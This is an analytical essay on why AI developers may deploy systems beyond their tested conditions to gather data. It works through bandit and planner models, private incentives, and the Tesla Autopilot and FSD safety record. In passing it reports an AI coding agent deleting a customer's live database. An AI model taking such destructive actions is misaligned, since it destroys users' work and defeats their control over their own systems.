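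A developer can create some of this difficulty without users. Zhu and colleagues made easy test tasks harder by starting the agent partway through one of its own failed runs, and made hard ones easier by starting it partway through a successful run. For one model, this halved the time needed to match the best score from ordinary training. The method works only for tasks the developer can already reproduce.

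### When users supply the variety

An algorithm can sometimes learn from a varied population without deliberately exploring. The main result is about contextual bandits, problems in which a decision-maker repeatedly sees a description of a person, picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. For example, a doctor choosing between two drugs sees how the patient does on the chosen drug but not how the patient would have done on the other.

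A greedy algorithm always picks the option that currently looks best. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) recalls the classic example in which the better option happens to fail on its first trial, the worse one happens to succeed, and the algorithm never tries the better one again. Most bandit algorithms therefore explore on purpose, which may be unethical if it means giving a patient the drug that looks worse.

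Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, show when this is unnecessary. In their model, a vector *X* describes each person, and option *i* yields a reward of *X*ᵀ*β*ᵢ plus random noise, where the algorithm has to learn the vector *β*ᵢ. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires some positive number *λ*₀ such that, for every vector *u*,

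*λ*min( E[ *X* *X*ᵀ · 1{*X*ᵀ*u* ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ *λ*₀.

The term 1{*X*ᵀ*u* ≥ 0} keeps only the people on one side of a dividing line through the origin. The matrix measures how much those people vary, and its smallest eigenvalue, *λ*min, is the variation in the direction where they vary least. So however such a line divides the population, the people on each side must still vary in every respect the model uses to predict rewards.

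The greedy algorithm draws this kind of line. With two options, it gives the first to everyone for whom *X*ᵀ(*β̂*₁ − *β̂*₂) is positive, where *β̂* is its current estimate of *β*. Under the diversity condition, each option goes to at least a fixed share of people however wrong the current estimates are, and those people vary enough to correct the errors. Under some further standard assumptions, the total regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing correctly) grows only logarithmically with the number of people, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve. Bastani and colleagues also cite a later test by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of others on more than 400.

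Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that small random variations affect every feature of every option. The data the greedy algorithm collects can then replace the data any other algorithm would have collected, though the developer needs somewhat more of it. In this setting, the developer has little reason to give one user a worse option to benefit later ones.

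A developer can replace deliberate randomness with wider access only if its users vary in the condition of interest. If no existing user has a live database, the data contains no variation in that respect and the diversity condition fails. To meet it, the developer has to admit people who have live databases, and these are the people the untested agent might harm.

Early users also bear a large share of the losses. If total losses grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of users, the first 1,000 users would lose as much as the next 999,000, because the logarithm of 1,000 is half the logarithm of a million. Regret adds all losses together, so one destroyed database can count the same as many small annoyances.

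The theorem covers only two options, and it excludes cases where one option has a fixed advantage that is the same for everyone. In such cases, one option can look better for the whole population, and the algorithm then never tries the other. With more options or less variety, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed only some probability of success. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which begins greedily, monitors the variety of data for each option, and starts exploring if that variety grows too slowly. The check also shows which option lacks data, so a person can decide whether to test it or drop it.

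Slivkins and colleagues describe more generally how a greedy algorithm gets stuck. It can settle on a false model that correctly predicts the result of the option it recommends. Since it keeps choosing that option, it never collects data that would contradict the model. They conclude that greedy learning seems to need both varied contexts and rewards that follow a formula with a limited number of unknowns. If rewards only change smoothly across contexts, it fails in almost every case. No short formula is likely to predict when a coding agent will damage a database. The theorem therefore helps explain why varied users are informative, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn what it needs from them.

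### When new conditions teach little

An agent that always fails may learn nothing from its failures. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that under several common training methods, a task the model never solves has no effect on the update. *SPEED-RL* (2025) finds that noise also overwhelms the training signal when the success rate is only close to 0% or 100%. As the failure rate rises from 50% towards 100%, users suffer more and the model learns less. The developer would need only a few attempts to learn that the agent is unfit for the condition, and further attempts would mostly harm users.

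Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage for language models in a way that helps explain this. They compare a model, *π̂*, with a reference distribution, *π*, and ask how often a response *y* drawn from the reference is at least *N* times less likely under the model:

Cov_N = P[ *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π̂*(*y* | *x*) ≥ *N* ].

Here *x* is the prompt, and a lower value means better coverage. Good coverage is provably necessary and sufficient for success when the model makes about *N* attempts and keeps the best one. Researchers also think training by reward needs some form of coverage. If an agent almost never handles a live database correctly, its developer may have to teach it with examples from elsewhere before live use can improve it.

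Data from familiar conditions can also make exposure to new ones unnecessary. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, trained simulated robots to pick up household objects in up to 144 combinations of object and scene. Success rates rose by as much as 58 percentage points in new scenes with familiar objects, and by as much as 39 points with new objects. Practice on spatulas seemed to help with knives and forks, which need a similar grip. But the method with the best overall results left the robot worse at picking up wine bottles than before training. Another method, which only chose among actions the original robot proposed, made it better at picking them up. Data from familiar conditions therefore transfers best to similar conditions, and a developer may not know whether a live database resembles a test copy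 in the relevant ways until it has tried both.

Even an informative condition can yield little useful data if the feedback is poor. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from logs of real conversations and used its content to improve a model. This helped on short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) disputes the idea that such feedback is inherently weak. In its experiments, feedback was highly effective at helping models revise flawed answers, but the language model judge often failed to recognise the real corrections. A developer that relies on an automatic judge might therefore discard useful feedback from its users.

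Failures that users miss also distort the estimate. If users in the untested condition notice and report one failure in ten, the 1,000 trials would still cause about 20 failures, but the developer would hear of only two and might put the failure rate at 0.2% instead of 2%.

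## When a developer gains from deploying more than society would choose

The first uses of a system in untested conditions teach a developer the most, but they may harm people. Whether the knowledge is worth the harm depends on how large the damage might be, whether anyone can stop it, and whose losses count. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) uses a simple model to study how a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses would make this choice. The planner's choice represents what society would choose, so it can serve as a standard for judging a private developer.

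### Deploying in order to learn

The model has two periods. Each unit of deployment brings a benefit *b* in each period. If the system is harmful, each unit also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner initially believes the system is harmful with probability *μ* and values the second period at *δ* times the first. In the first period, the planner deploys the system to a share *x* of its possible uses. If the system is harmful, the planner finds out with probability *x*, so full deployment always exposes the harm.

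With *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and *δ* = 0.9, a planner who cannot learn compares a benefit of 1 with an expected damage of 5*μ* and deploys if *μ* is below 0.20.

Now suppose that the planner can learn and can withdraw the system after the first period. Full deployment earns *b* − *μd* on average in the first period and reveals whether the system is harmful. If it is safe, which has probability 1 − *μ*, the planner deploys it again and earns *b*. If it is harmful, the planner withdraws it and earns nothing. The expected total is

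*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

which is positive when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

With these numbers the limit is about 0.32. (Gans's conference draft has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, a misprint that would raise the limit to 0.46.) At *μ* = 0.30, the planner expects to lose 0.50 in the first period, but the chance of a safe second period is worth 0.63. Learning therefore justifies some deployments that would not otherwise be worthwhile. However, the planner can only withdraw future uses, which would not restore a database that a coding agent deleted in the first period.

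In this version of the model, a partial release is never the best choice. At *μ* = 0.30, deploying to half the possible uses gives an expected total of −0.16, which is worse than doing nothing. The planner loses 0.25 in the first period, and if no harm appears, *μ* falls only to about 0.18, so the second period is barely worthwhile. Partial release does poorly because the chance of detection rises in direct proportion to deployment. With a coding agent, a developer usually learns more from the first hundred trials in a new condition than from the last hundred, which favours a small test. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That advice fits this kind of learning better than the reversible model does.

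The planner also has to notice the harm. If full deployment exposed a harmful system only one time in ten, the limit would drop from 0.32 to about 0.21, barely above the limit without learning. In the model, a period without bad news makes the planner more confident, but that is weak evidence of safety if users miss most failures or do not report them.

The other case is a deployment that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. If harm appears, the share *x* already deployed goes on causing damage in the second period. If no harm appears, the planner deploys to everyone. The expected total is

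*x*(*b* − *μd*) + *δ*(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The first two terms are what the planner would earn by deploying to a share *x* now and to everyone later, whatever happened. The third is the value of learning. With probability *μx* the planner discovers harm, and then saves *d* − *b* on each of the 1 − *x* units not yet deployed. Learning has no value if the planner has deployed nothing, because the harm stays hidden, or everything, because there is nothing left to hold back. The total is highest when

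*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*) / (2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)).

At *μ* = 0.20 the second term is zero, so the best first-period share is one half. Full deployment is best only if *μ* is below about 0.12. As *μ* rises above 0.20, the best share keeps falling, to about 41% at *μ* = 0.23, and above that, not deploying is better. (The draft sets this limit at about 0.27 because it omits the comparison with not deploying.) At *μ* = 0.20, the best plan is worth 0.72 if the planner can withdraw the system and 0.18 if it cannot.

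Reducing the damage can also substitute for learning. If customers' backups cut *d* from 5 to 2, deployment would be worthwhile up to *μ* = 0.50 without any learning. Gans points out that when deployment is reversible, such measures weaken the case for deploying in order to learn, because the knowledge would prevent less damage.

### When knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, many sectors of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may or may not lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate *λ*. While none has arrived, the probability *μ* that one is coming falls according to

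d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

The equation does not include the number of sectors using the technology, so society learns just as fast if nobody adopts it. In the numerical example, *μ* starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8%, regardless of adoption.

Because society gains the knowledge just by waiting, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. In the same example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption should be slower for the faster-growing technology partly because the damage from misuse grows with its capabilities, and partly because its benefits grow quickly enough that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

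Gans adds this kind of learning, which he calls lab learning, to his two-period model. A laboratory detects a harmful system with a fixed probability, regardless of how much anyone deploys. The table shows the best share to deploy in the first period, using the same *b*, *d* and *δ* as before and a 50% chance of detection by the laboratory.

| | Harm appears only through use | Harm may appear in a laboratory |
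|---|---|---|
| Reversible, *μ* = 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Reversible, *μ* = 0.30 | 100% | 0% |
| Irreversible, *μ* = 0.18 | 58% | 0% |
| Irreversible, *μ* = 0.30 | 0% | 0% |

The two columns differ only in their assumption about where knowledge comes from, and this accounts for most of the disagreement. At a 30% risk of harm, a planner with a laboratory waits one period for its result, while a planner without one deploys to everyone in order to find out. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that learning does not depend on adoption, but they acknowledge that early adoption "may facilitate learning". They suggest experiments in a few sectors for later work.

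Neither assumption fits every failure of a coding agent. A developer can know without deploying an agent to customers that it might delete a database if it has write access to the only copy. The developer can also use copies to measure, at least roughly, how often the agent confuses a test database with a real one. It is much harder to find out in a laboratory how often tired administrators approve a destructive command without reading it. Gans similarly says that laboratory results carry over when the process works the same way outside, but are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the system. He gives the example of schools, where AI may first make students less motivated and later give them new ways to learn.

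A developer that wants to rely on Gans's argument should therefore show that it cannot learn the same thing in a laboratory. It should also be able to detect the harm and be willing to stop, as a planner in the model always is.

### What a private developer leaves out

Developers make arguments much like Gans's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the only way to address AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". But a company weighs gains and losses differently from how a planner does.

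An illustration with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a developer keeps the whole benefit of 1 per unit, gains another 0.5 from the data, and bears 30% of the damage. If the system is harmful, the developer's share of the damage is 1.5 per unit. Considering one period alone, it deploys whenever

1.5 > 1.5*μ*,

which is true at any *μ* below 1. At *μ* = 0.90, the developer expects to gain 0.15 per unit. Everyone together expects to lose 3.5, or 3.0 if the data benefits society as much as it benefits the developer.

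The developer would deploy up to *μ* = 1, five times the planner's limit of 0.20, and the data accounts for the smaller part of the difference. A developer that gained from data but bore all the damage would deploy up to *μ* = 0.30. If the data led to better products for everyone, a planner would choose the same limit, so wanting data does not in itself distort the decision. A developer that gained nothing from data but bore only 30% of the damage would deploy up to *μ* = 0.67. The two together raise the limit to 1, because data adds to the appeal of a deployment that was already too attractive to the developer.

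The example also undermines the case for early deployment as a way to discover harm. If this developer learned for certain that its system was harmful, it would still earn 1.5 per unit and bear 1.5 in damage, so it would have no financial reason to stop. If the data were slightly more valuable, it would prefer to continue. Evidence of harm is valuable to Gans's planner because the planner would respond by withdrawing the system. This developer would gain nothing from that evidence, so it might not look hard for it, even though it would collect the records that could improve its product.

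Guerreiro and colleagues derive excessive deployment from a fuller model that includes no gain from training data. In the model, a single developer sells an AI system to households, and each additional user raises the harm to the whole population. The developer counts at most its own exposure to that harm, while a social planner counts everyone's. Both can start with a limited release, called a beta test, and decide later whether to expand. The first few users provide the most information, so a small test is often worthwhile for both.

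The developer still chooses a larger test than the planner would, because it expects to lose less from each extra user. The best size for the test depends on the value of the information divided by the expected loss from one more user. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, doubling this ratio quadruples the best number of testers. A developer that ignored enough of the harm to double the ratio would therefore test on four times as many people as the planner would. For a range of test results, the developer would also sell the system to everyone when the planner would withdraw it.

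Part of the gap comes from beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues assume, without proving it, that developers expect less harm than the rest of society does, though a developer may sometimes be better informed than its critics. Optimism would have the same effect as bearing less of the damage, and a regulator could not easily tell which was the cause.

### How much customer data is worth

The 0.5 in the illustration was invented, and the real value of customer data is hard to establish. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, study how two companies compete when each can improve its product by learning from its customers. In their model, a product's value has a fixed part and a part that grows with past use until more data stops helping. The companies set prices in every period, and each may sell below cost to gain customers and data.

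Suppose an established coding agent is worth 10 more to each customer than it was before its maker learned from data, and its maker has nothing left to learn. A newcomer's product is as good as the established agent was before that learning, and one period of use would raise its value by 12. The established company can sell at cost, so the newcomer must charge 10 below cost to attract anyone in the first period. After that, its product is better by 2, and it can charge 2 above cost in every later period. With *δ* = 0.9, those later profits are worth 18 today. The newcomer therefore gains 8, and society gains the same amount from having the better product.

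Hagiu and Wright prove that in their main model, the company that creates more value in the long run always wins. Selling below cost can therefore be socially efficient. A cheap or generous trial of a coding agent is not in itself a sign that its developer is deploying too much. The low price lets early customers share in the value of what the developer will learn from them.

Their model includes no harm to outsiders. If the newcomer's first period also caused 9 of damage to people who were not its customers, society would lose 1 overall, and the newcomer would still gain 8. Competition would still lead to the deployment, because nobody in the bargaining would represent the people harmed.

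A newcomer with less data can still overtake the leader, as in the example, if it learns faster or has more left to learn. In the model, the winning company earns more if one customer's data improves the product for all customers than if it improves the product only for that customer. A coding agent that learns to handle unusual databases would give its developer more of an advantage than one that only learns each user's preferred style. The advantage is also likely to be larger if the data comes from untested conditions, which existing records do not cover.

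Evidence from real markets is thin. ICLE, a think tank sceptical of treating data as a barrier to competition, wrote that there are few economic studies of data network effects and that they offer little empirical support. Hagiu and Wright cite one study, by Schaefer and colleagues, which found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches. Neither source has much information about the kind of record a developer gets when an agent fails on a customer's live system.

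Some of a developer's gain from data is not a gain to society. PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative* reports that companies can use data to extract more money from customers, for example by charging different people different prices. If the 0.5 in the illustration came from this, a planner would not count it.

The incentive can also be too weak. When products have to be free, a newcomer cannot compensate its first users for choosing a worse product. In the example, those users would choose the established agent, and the newcomer would never get the data to improve. The established company can also win too often if customers expect everyone else to choose it. A developer may explore less if it expects to receive a rival's data. Hagiu and Wright find that the prospect of compulsory data sharing can make a company less willing to subsidise its own customers. Gans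 raises the same problem between countries, since each can wait to learn from the others' deployments. Too few people may then try the system, even though those who do face more harm than a planner would accept.

### What holds developers back

Developers take some of the damage into account, and for some failures that share could be much higher than the 30% in the illustration. The most immediate restraint comes from customers. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, customers pay less for a system they expect to harm them, so the developer bears these losses through a lower price. A coding agent known for deleting its users' work would not sell well. This restraint is weaker if customers do not foresee the harm, and it hardly works when the harm falls on someone else. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the gap between private and social choices grows when users ignore harm to themselves,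 since they then pay full price for a product that is worth less.

Reputation has a similar effect, but usually after harm has occurred. Replit separated its customers' test and live databases after its agent deleted a customer's data and the incident was widely reported. The publicity worked because an identifiable customer could name the company and describe what its agent had done. By contrast, the harm from a small security flaw in thousands of programs is diffuse, delayed and hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that each of these gives companies less reason to invest in safety.

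Liability can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders as well, if the people harmed can prove what happened. But a company cannot lose more than it has. A start-up worth $50 million that might cause $1 billion of damage could pay for at most 5% of it. Insurance could cover more of the damage and give the insurer a reason to check the start-up's safeguards. However, major insurers have recently sought to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, according to Guerreiro and colleagues.

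A company's own potential losses may not limit its deployment enough. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose deployment of capable AI exposes it to security breaches. The firm may deploy much less than it would without that risk, but if outsiders bear part of the loss from a breach, it still deploys at least as much as would be best for society. A regulator that can limit deployment but cannot make the firm spend more on defence has to reduce deployment further to compensate.

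The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, however, that competition can discourage caution, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but with limited evidence on how well these work over time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the pressure to increase because AI is cutting the cost of producing work much faster than people can keep up with checking it. A company that deploys unchecked agents saves the cost of checking, while some of the risk falls on others.

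Even so, developers sometimes limit access to a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model, in a programme called Project Glasswing, partly to learn about its risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that a company would do this voluntarily. In their model, a company does so when its own exposure to the harm is greater than what it would earn from a full release. One case is not enough to tell how often that condition holds, or whether the group was as small as a planner would have chosen.

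Wanting data can lead a developer to choose a safer kind of release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists usage data among the private benefits of keeping a model on the developer's own servers instead of publishing its weights. A developer usually gets no records from copies that other people run, and it cannot withdraw those copies. A developer that wants data therefore has a reason to choose hosting, which is more reversible. The paper warns that this incentive may also lead a developer to restrict access more than society would want, because it captures the revenue from restriction and ignores the defensive uses others would have made of an open model.

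### Who bears the cost of exploration

Even a deployment that benefits society overall can place its burdens on very few people. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. The current user would prefer the option that looks best now, and a system has a reason to try something else only because later users will benefit from what it learns.

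They illustrate this with drivers who must cross one of two bridges. A navigation service does not know which bridge is faster. Of every million drivers, 950,000 belong to a majority that can reach only the top bridge. The minority consists of 47,500 drivers who can reach only the bottom bridge and 2,500 who can reach both. The service uses a common algorithm that favours an option when little is known about it and it might turn out to be good.

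The majority's trips soon give the service plenty of data on the top bridge, so it tends to send the 2,500 over the bottom bridge to learn more about that one. If the bottom bridge is slower, these drivers lose time they would have saved if the service had never had any majority users. If it is faster, they gain from the majority's presence. Only these drivers can lose from a wrong choice, because only they have a choice of bridges. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do nearly as well for the minority as the better of the two arrangements, with and without the majority. The effect nearly disappears if users' circumstances are varied enough and the service always picks the option that currently looks best.

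The first customers with live databases are in a similar position to the 2,500 drivers. The developer can learn about such databases only from these customers, so they will experience most of the failures, although later customers will get most of the benefit.

The benefit of such trials can be much larger than the harm. In the earlier example, 1,000 trials in an untested condition caused about 20 failures. Suppose the developer used them to reduce the failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. Over the next million tasks, the agent would fail about 1,000 times instead of 20,000. A planner who compared these totals would probably approve the trials, unless the developer could have found the faults on copies. The customers harmed by the 20 failures would still bear their losses unless someone compensated them. With savings on this scale, the developer could usually afford to compensate them, and a developer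 that couldn't would have reason to doubt whether the trials were worthwhile.

Customers are easier to compensate than outsiders. A customer who knows that a feature is experimental can ask for a discount, keep backups or refuse to use it. But if an AI agent deletes a rental company's database, a renter who loses a booking has no contract with the agent's developer and got no discount in advance. The price of the trial therefore cannot reflect the renter's risk.

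People contribute data unequally too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that companies obtain users' data for free to improve their models, while users have to request its removal or contest its use. GitHub's default exempts business customers, so hobbyists and freelancers supply much of the data, and large organisations can benefit from the improved models without supplying any. An organisation can still suffer from a new version's failures, but it is more likely than a freelancer to have tested backups and a contract that specifies who pays.

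## Driver assistance outside its design conditions

Cars provide the longest public record of a developer allowing use outside the conditions its system was designed for. In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, asked Tesla to confine its driver-assistance software to those conditions. Tesla declined. Its customers have since driven billions of miles with the software engaged, and Tesla values the data from those miles for training. If the value of data makes developers more permissive, the effect should be visible at Tesla, but a company that cared only about sales might have behaved in much the same way.

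### Design conditions and the attentive driver

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its engineers designed it for. Tests may not have shown that the system works in all of these conditions, so its design domain can differ from its validated regime.

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. At Level 4, the software needs no human driver in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2 systems.

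According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Tesla designed Autopilot for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. Tesla told drivers not to use the system on city streets, on winding roads or in bad weather with poor visibility. But drivers could switch Autopilot on almost anywhere it could detect lane markings.

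In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway at an ordinary intersection, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Fortune's *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) reported that Brown had set the cruise control to 74 mph, above the 65-mph limit, and that the two drivers had at least 10 seconds to notice each other. The NTSB faulted Brown for relying too much on the system. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also faulted Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot outside its intended environment. Brown's family said the car was not to blame, and that zero tolerance for deaths would stop innovation.

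In recommendation H-17-41, the NTSB then asked Tesla and other carmakers to add safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five other companies replied with the steps they were taking, but Tesla had still not formally replied by February 2020.

By then a very similar crash had occurred in Delray Beach, Florida, where a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path in March 2019. The car neither braked nor warned its driver, who died. More than 34 roads and driveways joined that stretch of highway within about five miles, so it was clearly outside Autopilot's design domain. Data from the Williston crash could protect later users only if Tesla acted on it, but almost three years later Autopilot still did not recognise a crossing truck as a hazard and still operated on roads where trucks cross.

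The 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the main subject of the NTSB's 2020 report, is a less clear example of use outside design conditions. Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph while the driver was probably playing a phone game. The lane markings had faded, but the road was a major divided highway, the kind Autopilot was designed for. A limit based only on road type would probably not have prevented the crash.

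Tesla told the NTSB that design-domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". On this view, Autopilot can be safe even on an undivided road if the driver stays ready to take over. The NTSB objected that people are bad at supervising a machine that usually works. Most crashes give a driver less than three seconds to react. At the time of the Mountain View crash, Autopilot let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes in some highway conditions. Even after later updates, a driver at 90 mph could travel a quarter of a mile before the first alert.

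Tighter limits were technically possible. The NTSB noted that Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road they were on. European rules also required a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and Tesla said it had designed its cars there to comply.

The NTSB also asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behaved while using Autopilot. Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had no such analysis and relied on engineering experience, complaints and reviews of incidents. A company would presumably have done that analysis if it had allowed wide use to measure Autopilot's safety, but might not have if it wanted training data or sales.

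### What became of the recommendations

In October 2021, the NTSB's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, after Tesla had begun letting owners request a trial version of FSD, which also steers on city streets. Claims Journal (2021) reported Homendy's complaint that Tesla had released it without first addressing "the very design shortcomings" implicated in earlier fatal crashes. FSD also made recommendation H-17-41 less useful. It asks carmakers to keep a system within its design domain, so a company can comply by declaring a wider domain, even if the system doesn't work well there.

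PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* noted that the NTSB can only make recommendations. The NTSB addressed several of its requests to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Request | Classification in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-41 | Tesla and other carmakers | Limit use to design conditions | Unacceptable response (Tesla) |
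| H-17-42 | Tesla and other carmakers | Monitor driver attention better | Unacceptable response (Tesla) |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Verify that carmakers limit use to design conditions | Unacceptable response |
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the data that crash investigators need | Unacceptable response |
| H-17-39 and H-17-40 | NHTSA | Require carmakers to record and report that data | Unacceptable response |
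| H-20-2 | NHTSA | Investigate Autopilot for defects, including use outside its domain | New |
| H-20-3 and H-20-4 | NHTSA | Set and enforce standards for driver monitoring | New |

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an online list that records closures up to September 2024, marks none of these recommendations as closed. It marks only one partial-automation recommendation as closed, the related H-17-43.

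In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen the software's checks on driver attention. The recall did not restrict Autopilot to divided highways.

### Federal investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has since pursued two main investigations of FSD, one on poor visibility and one on traffic violations. FSD relies on cameras alone, because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The software is supposed to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which it may have failed to do so. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash.

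These findings concern particular crashes, and NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more incidents. According to the news site Electrek, NHTSA typically completes this stage within 18 months and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for messages and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already given the agency. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) called the document particularly relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive but does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

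Tesla was slow to develop a fix after the fatal crash in November 2023. It reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA opened the other investigation in October 2025 with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which listed 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most involved cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Many of the details are owners' allegations, but NHTSA said it had identified incidents in which FSD's commands caused a car to break traffic laws. It has not found a defect here either. In March 2026, it gave Tesla more time to answer its questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo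 Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

Several red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. In this case, deployment revealed a repeatable fault that Tesla could correct, but drivers discovered it in live traffic.

Both investigations bear on Tesla's argument about driver responsibility, because even an attentive driver can't correct a mistake without enough warning. Newsday reports that Tesla has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly warns drivers to be ready to intervene. NHTSA agrees that the driver remains fully responsible, but it is investigating whether FSD makes unexpected moves that leave drivers too little time to respond, and whether it alerts them when its visibility becomes poor.

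A report that driver assistance was engaged during a fatal crash does not establish that it caused the crash. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. The newest concerned a Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases in federal records. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) covered a case in which the driver had overridden the software.

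In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely, without a recall. Tesla had already updated the software, partly to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation on the cameras, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla has long argued that its software makes driving safer. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) quotes the company's figures of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. If the comparison were fair, 10 billion miles would involve about 1,900 major collisions with FSD and about 15,000 with average drivers. Restricting FSD could then cause far more deaths than it prevented, and allowing its use would be worthwhile even without the training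 data.

The comparison has several problems. Electrek notes that Tesla counts crashes differently from the federal data it uses for the average driver. FSD and human drivers may also travel on different mixes of roads. Suppose that they were equally safe on each type of road, with one crash per 2 million miles on highways and one per 500,000 miles on city streets. If 80% of FSD's miles but only 30% of human miles were on highways, FSD would average one crash per 1.25 million miles and human drivers one per 645,000. FSD would look almost twice as safe. This effect alone would not easily explain the eightfold gap in Tesla's figures, but the age of the cars and the habits of their owners could also contribute to the gap.

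The FSD figure also measures the software and a human driver together. Crashes that the driver prevented do not appear in it, so it cannot show how safe FSD would be alone. When a driver takes over just before a crash, the software may no longer be engaged at impact. NHTSA's visibility investigation therefore counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the preceding 15 seconds.

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led Tesla to under-report such crashes for part of the period it examined. The agency has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by model and driving mode, including manual driving. This would allow a fairer comparison between similar Teslas with and without FSD, although drivers would still choose when to switch it on.

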